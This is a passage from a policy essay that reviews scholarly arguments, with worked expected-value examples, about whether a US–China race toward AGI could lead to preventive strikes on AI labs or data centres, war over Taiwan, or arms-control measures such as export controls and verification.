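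The formula shows how these advantages can outweigh the smaller stake. Suppose the state that is behind sees a 30 per cent chance that its rival's AGI would lead to domination, a loss of 100. Stopping the project is then worth 30. If an attack has a 30 per cent chance of working, the expected benefit is 9. If the attack costs 5 to mount and carries a 30 per cent risk of retaliation that would do 100 units of harm, the expected loss is 35, so the state does not attack.

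Now suppose the state with the monopoly assigns a value of 40 to keeping it. AGI raises its chance of a successful attack to 70 per cent and lowers the risk of retaliation to 10 per cent. The expected benefit of attacking is 28 and the expected cost is 15, so it attacks, even though it has much less to lose than a state facing domination.

With these numbers, the monopolist would not attack if the risk of retaliation were above 23 per cent. The argument therefore depends heavily on whether AGI would protect its owner from nuclear retaliation, and Fearon and others doubt that it would. The argument also requires that the rival could catch up, because a state that would stay ahead forever would have no need to attack anyone who built AGI later.

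The nuclear record gives the finding some support. When Israel bombed reactors in Iraq and Syria, it was almost certainly the only country in the region with nuclear weapons. The United States already had the bomb when it attacked Iran. But it did not attack the Soviet Union to keep its nuclear monopoly, or China to stop it from getting the bomb. Nuclear-armed states attacked states seeking the bomb mainly when the target was much weaker, and AGI might make even a great power look weak.

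If Burdette and Demelash are right, the danger of war would persist even after the United States won the race to AGI. An American government with AGI might be tempted to attack Chinese laboratories to keep China from building its own. China would have reason to fear such an attack, which would give it one more motive to strike before the United States had AGI.

### The argument that a race would bring war

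Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, take the danger of war more seriously. People who want the United States to race for superintelligence assume that it would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational, well informed and concerned above all with survival. Katzke and Futerman argue that if these assumptions are true, China and Russia would see an American project as a threat to their existence and might risk a war to stop it.

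Katzke and Futerman argue that a state could race to superintelligence without a serious risk of war only if its rivals did not understand what superintelligence meant, if it could keep the project secret, or if the race was close enough for its rivals to think they might win. They reject ignorance because it contradicts the assumption that governments are well informed, and they think the project would be too large to hide. A close race remains possible, but the United States could not count on winning it.

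A close race gives each side less reason to attack because each still has a fair chance of winning. Suppose a state values winning at 50 and losing at −100, and expects an attack to leave it at −40 on average. If it thinks it has a 45 per cent chance of winning, the expected value of staying in the race is 0.45 × 50 − 0.55 × 100 = −32.5, so it doesn't attack. If its chance falls to 30 per cent, the expected value falls to −55, and it attacks. The threshold in this example is a 40 per cent chance of winning. A bigger American lead might therefore make both an American victory and an attack by the rival more likely.

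An attack that provoked full nuclear retaliation would be as bad for China as an American superintelligence. Katzke and Futerman think China might instead try a limited attack with cyberweapons, conventional missiles or even tactical nuclear weapons, hoping to destroy enough computing power to remove the American lead. China could be more likely to attack if it had a way to do so without nuclear weapons, because a full American response would seem less likely.

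Katzke and Futerman call this a preemptive attack, though by the usual definitions it would be preventive. Their argument is sound if its assumptions hold, but the two governments may not share those assumptions. Officials in Washington could believe in a decisive advantage and race for it while officials in Beijing dismissed the idea. Beijing would then lack this reason to attack, at least until it changed its mind. Katzke and Futerman also say that superintelligence would give a decisive advantage only if it arrived in a sudden leap, since otherwise rivals could keep up or interfere. But the more sudden the leap, the less time a rival has to see it coming and attack.

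The decision to attack would depend heavily on whether leaders believed that a country which alone built superintelligence would gain a decisive strategic advantage. In *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, Oscar Delaney puts the chance that it would above 50 per cent. One reader, who had studied the question earlier that year, put it below 10 per cent, because it would be so hard to disarm a nuclear power reliably or to develop weapons that guaranteed victory.

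The difference could decide whether a state attacks. Suppose the state would lose 100 if it were dominated, and an attack has a 60 per cent chance of preventing that. At Delaney's lower limit of 50 per cent, the expected benefit of attacking is 0.6 × 0.5 × 100 = 30. At 10 per cent it is 6. If the expected loss from attacking, including the risk of retaliation, is 20, a government that agreed with Delaney would attack and one that agreed with the reader would not.

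Another reader thought governments would not feel threatened by AI as they would by a missile. In this reader's view, even superintelligence would mostly look like a useful commercial product, and its military uses would develop slowly and out of sight, much as armed forces gradually adopted computers. This objection is about what leaders would notice, so it could be right even if Delaney is right about the technology.

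Delaney's later estimates are more worrying than Burdette and Demelash's verdict of "low", but the gap is smaller than it looks. He gives a 70 per cent chance that China would feel threatened and a 60 per cent chance that it would then turn to sabotage, which together imply a 42 per cent chance of serious attacks. That figure includes cyberattacks, which governments already carry out without going to war. Delaney also thinks the United States would more likely than not back down. The chance that China attacks and the United States does not back down is 0.42 × 0.4, or about 17 per cent, and only some of those cases would end in war.

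Delaney also mentions a reason China might not launch a preventive attack even if it expected to be outmatched. An American government able to defeat China might decide it wasn't worth doing, because the United States would lose trade, divert resources from its own growth and still run some risk of losing cities. China would have to trust future American governments to reach the same conclusion.

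### Belief and disbelief

According to Mueller, the AI race would lead to war only if it gave leaders a motive to use force and if deterrence failed. Both depend on what leaders expect, so how fast they think AGI is approaching matters more than how fast it really is.

Leaders' beliefs about AI seem to vary widely. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's statement "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" but expect many policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction because they have no experience of it. Such complacency makes preventive war less likely, but it also makes governments careless about the risk of losing control of AI.

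This disbelief may not last. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI experts that Rendall and colleagues cite, the combined estimate gave AI a 50 per cent chance of outperforming people at nearly all tasks by 2047. Many experts have since shortened their forecasts, and a government that ignored AGI when it seemed 20 years away may react differently if its own scientists expect it in two. Rendall and colleagues also recall that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. Kennedy chose a blockade rather than an attack, which suggests that a frightened leader would look for a limited step first.

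RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general* suggests that uncertainty about AI might make the pressure to attack especially strong, but might also discourage leaders from taking great risks when they can't tell how large or how near the danger is. An uncertain leader may imagine the worst but still want better evidence before approving a missile strike.

Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, concludes from Burdette and Demelash's work that if belief in powerful AI makes leaders more likely to attack, people who explain the technology to governments may be making war more likely. He does not think they should withhold this information, though he admits the argument for sharing it isn't conclusive. Mueller recommends that the country in the lead avoid exaggerating what AGI could do for its armed forces. He concedes that the American government has little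 influence on this subject compared with companies that need to excite investors.

Saying less about AGI would work only for a while. If AGI did shift power quickly, a government that had heard little about it would find out late, with few options left.

Role-playing games offer a little evidence of what people do once they accept that AI is powerful. In *Intelligence Rising*, teams play the governments and companies in an AI race. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) drew on the experience of facilitators who had run 43 games over four years. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) reports that when teams playing governments saw themselves falling behind, they sometimes used military force to stop the leader from deploying "radically transformative AI". The game's developers said this concern had been growing over time.

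In these cases the state that was behind attacked, whereas Burdette and Demelash consider a state with a monopoly more likely to attack. The games can't settle this disagreement, because players know the game is about transformative AI, so they don't have the doubts that might hold back a real president, and nobody dies when they order an attack. The games do suggest that once people stop doubting the technology, they fairly readily want to stop a rival that is winning.

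### Whether speed calms or alarms rivals

In Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps argues that a faster race could be safer because it would shorten the period of uncertainty before AGI, which she thinks is the most dangerous time. During that period, states know that something is coming but not how far a rival has got or what it would do, so they assume the worst. Her example is the early nuclear age, when the United States and the Soviet Union went through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba between 1945 and 1962.

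She also expects AGI to help prevent wars. She thinks most crises escalate because adversaries misread each other, and that AGI could simulate how a rival would react to sanctions, a blockade or a troop movement. If both sides' systems gave similar forecasts, their leaders would be less likely to surprise each other.

Miles Brundage, in the same collection, thinks speed is the danger. He says companies in a hurry have already cut safety testing from months to weeks or days. The Cold War became fairly stable only after both sides had spent decades developing ideas such as mutual assured destruction, talking to each other and building trust, while an AI race could change the military situation within weeks or months. He also warns of a "flash war", in which automated systems react to one another and escalate before people understand what is happening.

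Some of the disagreement comes from different assumptions. Kreps imagines a race in which governments can observe test scores, the size of training runs and other signs of progress, and she expects full AGI to take 15 to 30 years. Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. The pace of AI progress in 2026 fits his forecast better than hers. Secrecy at leading laboratories also makes a fast, secret race look more likely than the fast, open one she imagines.

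Shortening the uncertain period reduces the total risk of war only if it doesn't raise the annual risk too much. Suppose the annual risk is 2 per cent. The total risk is then about 26 per cent over 15 years, but only about 6 per cent over three. If squeezing the same changes into three years raises the annual risk to 10 per cent, however, the total is about 27 per cent, slightly more than over the original 15 years.

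Kreps's argument addresses wars that start because states misjudge each other. It applies much less to the commitment problem, which depends on how fast power shifts. A fast and open race would remove the misjudgement but make the commitment problem worse.

### What China might do instead

If China chose to be a "fast follower" and copy American AI, as Mueller suggests it might, an attack would damage the laboratories whose research it hoped to steal. China's leaders might also doubt that Washington could control and use an AGI that belonged to a private company.

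Following the leader works only if a rival can copy the technology before the leader turns it into power. Suppose China could copy an American AGI within a year, and the United States needed three years to build a decisive military advantage from it. China would have two years to spare. Mueller assumes that economies and armies would take more than a few years to absorb AGI, which favours the follower. But if an intelligence explosion cut the three years to six months, a copy that took a year would come too late.

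According to Katzke and Futerman, Chinese strategists stress "asymmetric strategic stability", which depends on each side remaining vulnerable to the other. An American AI that could protect the United States from Chinese missiles would destroy this balance, so Beijing could feel threatened even if it did not believe in superintelligence. China's promise never to use nuclear weapons first would not rule out cyberattacks or conventional missile strikes, and its recent nuclear build-up has led some people to doubt the promise.

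If Rendall and colleagues are right to doubt that Beijing is racing to superintelligence, Beijing probably does not think its survival depends on winning the race. These are outsiders' judgements, though, and a secretly alarmed government would have good reason to look calm.

Russia may have a stronger motive than China to attack. Delaney points out that Russia can't otherwise compete in AI, so it has no prospect of winning the race and less hope than China of catching up afterwards. It also has a much larger nuclear arsenal. Most writing on the AI race treats it as a contest between two countries, but an agreement between those two would do little to reassure a third that expected to lose to both.

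### Taiwan

AI might contribute to a war without being its main cause, and Taiwan is the most likely place for this to happen. China claims the island, and the United States arms it and might defend it. Taiwanese factories also make a large share of the world's advanced chips. Rendall and colleagues think an AI race would increase existing tensions and make a crisis in the Taiwan Strait more likely to turn into war.

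Taiwan's chip factories would be a tempting target for a state that wanted to slow American AI. They are among the few essential parts of the American supply chain outside the territory of a nuclear power, so an attacker could hit them without striking the United States. A blockade alone might stop the chips from leaving. But existing American data centres would keep running, and China would risk the war with the United States that it has so far avoided. A government that already wanted Taiwan might still see the damage to American AI as a further benefit.

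The quarrel is much older than the AI race, but the race could also affect the timing of an invasion. A Chinese leader who expected American AI to make an invasion impossible in five years would have the ordinary preventive reason to invade sooner, even if nobody discussed superintelligence. An American president who expected the same might see less reason to compromise now.

If a war over Taiwan began for any reason, AI projects on both sides would be in danger. Mueller notes that either country might attack its rival's AI industry to pressure the rival or to weaken its economy and armed forces. Delaney thinks attacks on American soil would seem less outlandish once fighting had started.

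An attack adds less risk in wartime than in peacetime. Suppose a strike on American data centres has an expected benefit of 20 units for China, and mounting it means a loss of 5. In peacetime, a 50 per cent risk of retaliation that would do 60 units of harm adds an expected loss of 30. The total of 35 exceeds the benefit, so China holds back. In the middle of a war, the United States may already be hitting Chinese targets as hard as it dares. If the strike would add only 10 units of expected harm from retaliation, the total falls to 15 and China goes ahead. Governments that want to protect their AI projects therefore have good reason to prevent a war over Taiwan, even if they think an attack on those projects is very unlikely in peacetime.

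### Protecting, threatening and reassuring

Mueller, in Kreps and colleagues, groups the ways to avert a preventive attack into three strategies. A state can protect its AI projects (deterrence by denial), threaten to retaliate (deterrence by punishment), or reassure its rival so that the rival has less to fear from leaving the projects alone. Reassurance lowers *B*, the benefit of stopping the project. In the first example of deterrence, the attacker expected to gain 30 and lose 25. If reassurance cut *B* from 100 to 80, the expected gain would fall to 24, less than the expected loss, and the attack would no longer be worthwhile.

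Protection includes concealment, stronger buildings, spare capacity, and defences against missiles and hackers. Burdette and Demelash also recommend spreading work across well-protected data centres so that no single site is essential. But a state pays most of the cost in advance, and an attacker can look for whatever the state has left unprotected. Companies may also resist measures that make their data centres less efficient. Mueller's version of this strategy includes destroying a rival's means of attack before it can use them. Between the United States and China, that could start the war it was supposed to prevent.

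Threats may cost less, because the United States already pays for armed forces able to fight China. They deter large attacks better than small ones, which might not seem worth a war. A state can make a threat more believable by placing likely targets near civilians, which makes an attack more likely to escalate. Supporters of MAIM recommend the opposite, keeping data centres away from civilians, and placing them nearby would endanger people just to make a threat more believable.

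Reassurance matters most when a rival is desperate. Japan's leaders attacked the United States in 1941, despite poor chances in a long war, because they thought the alternative was worse. Mueller can imagine Chinese leaders feeling the same if they expected a decisive defeat in the AI race. To reassure China, the United States could offer to develop some AI jointly, exchange technology or be more open about its plans. Even a project that included American allies but not China might reassure Beijing a little, if the allies seemed likely to restrain Washington.

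He warns that a reputation changes slowly and that rivals believe actions more than words. Rewards work best when they last only as long as the other side behaves well. The strategies can also undermine one another. A state can't be both well protected and vulnerable enough to reassure its rivals, and technology shared with a rival may help it attack. Better methods of tracing an attack to its source are useful whichever strategy a state prefers.

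Export controls on chips can hold a rival back without force. They cost far less than a war and don't risk nuclear retaliation, but companies and governments can get around them. Brundage cites a report that Chinese companies had evaded the controls by flying suitcases of hard drives abroad, and points out that a country can run a data center in another country. He also notes that if China builds its own chip industry, China and the United States will depend on each other less and may have less reason to negotiate.

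The controls may also weaken the two things that make a Chinese attack unlikely. Without enough chips, China can't quickly follow an American breakthrough and has less hope of winning the race. In the earlier example, controls that cut China's chance of winning from 45 to 30 per cent would turn it from a competitor into an attacker. How serious this risk is depends on how much Beijing fears American AI. Controls may simply slow China down if that fear is very small, but they could push it towards force if the fear becomes great, unless the United States offered something in return.

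An agreement to hold back would need a way to check that both sides were keeping it, and experts disagree about whether that is possible. Katzke and Futerman think it is, because a superintelligence project would look quite different from civilian AI and would be separate from the ordinary economy. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also in Kreps and colleagues, place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control. They argue that civilian and military systems are nearly indistinguishable and both in wide use, so inspectors who looked closely enough to catch cheating would also see military and commercial secrets. Vaynman and Volpe propose instead that leading states and companies form a cartel to enforce standards, such as distinct hardware or watermarks, that would make military AI recognisable.

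Vaynman and Volpe's description fits the present better than Katzke and Futerman's, because the companies trying to automate AI research also sell AI to the public. Katzke and Futerman could still be right about a secret government programme in the desert. Vaynman and Volpe's cartel would help a state see what its rival's army was doing, but not whether a commercial laboratory was close to superintelligence.

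AI might eventually make promises easier to trust. Delaney suggests that reliable lie detection could show whether leaders meant to keep a treaty, and that a country could build its AI to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments. A rival would have to be sure that nobody could remove this safeguard or train another system without it. Delaney doubts that the United States would want to restrict itself this way.

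Governments have found it easier to agree on narrower rules. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons. This makes a flash war less likely if both sides keep to it, but it doesn't reduce a state's fear of losing the race. Brundage also proposes that governments notify each other of major new models, allow visits to each other's laboratories and do joint research on keeping AI under control. He wants them to begin before a crisis, unlike the nuclear powers, which set up their hotlines only after the Cuban missile crisis had shown the need for them.
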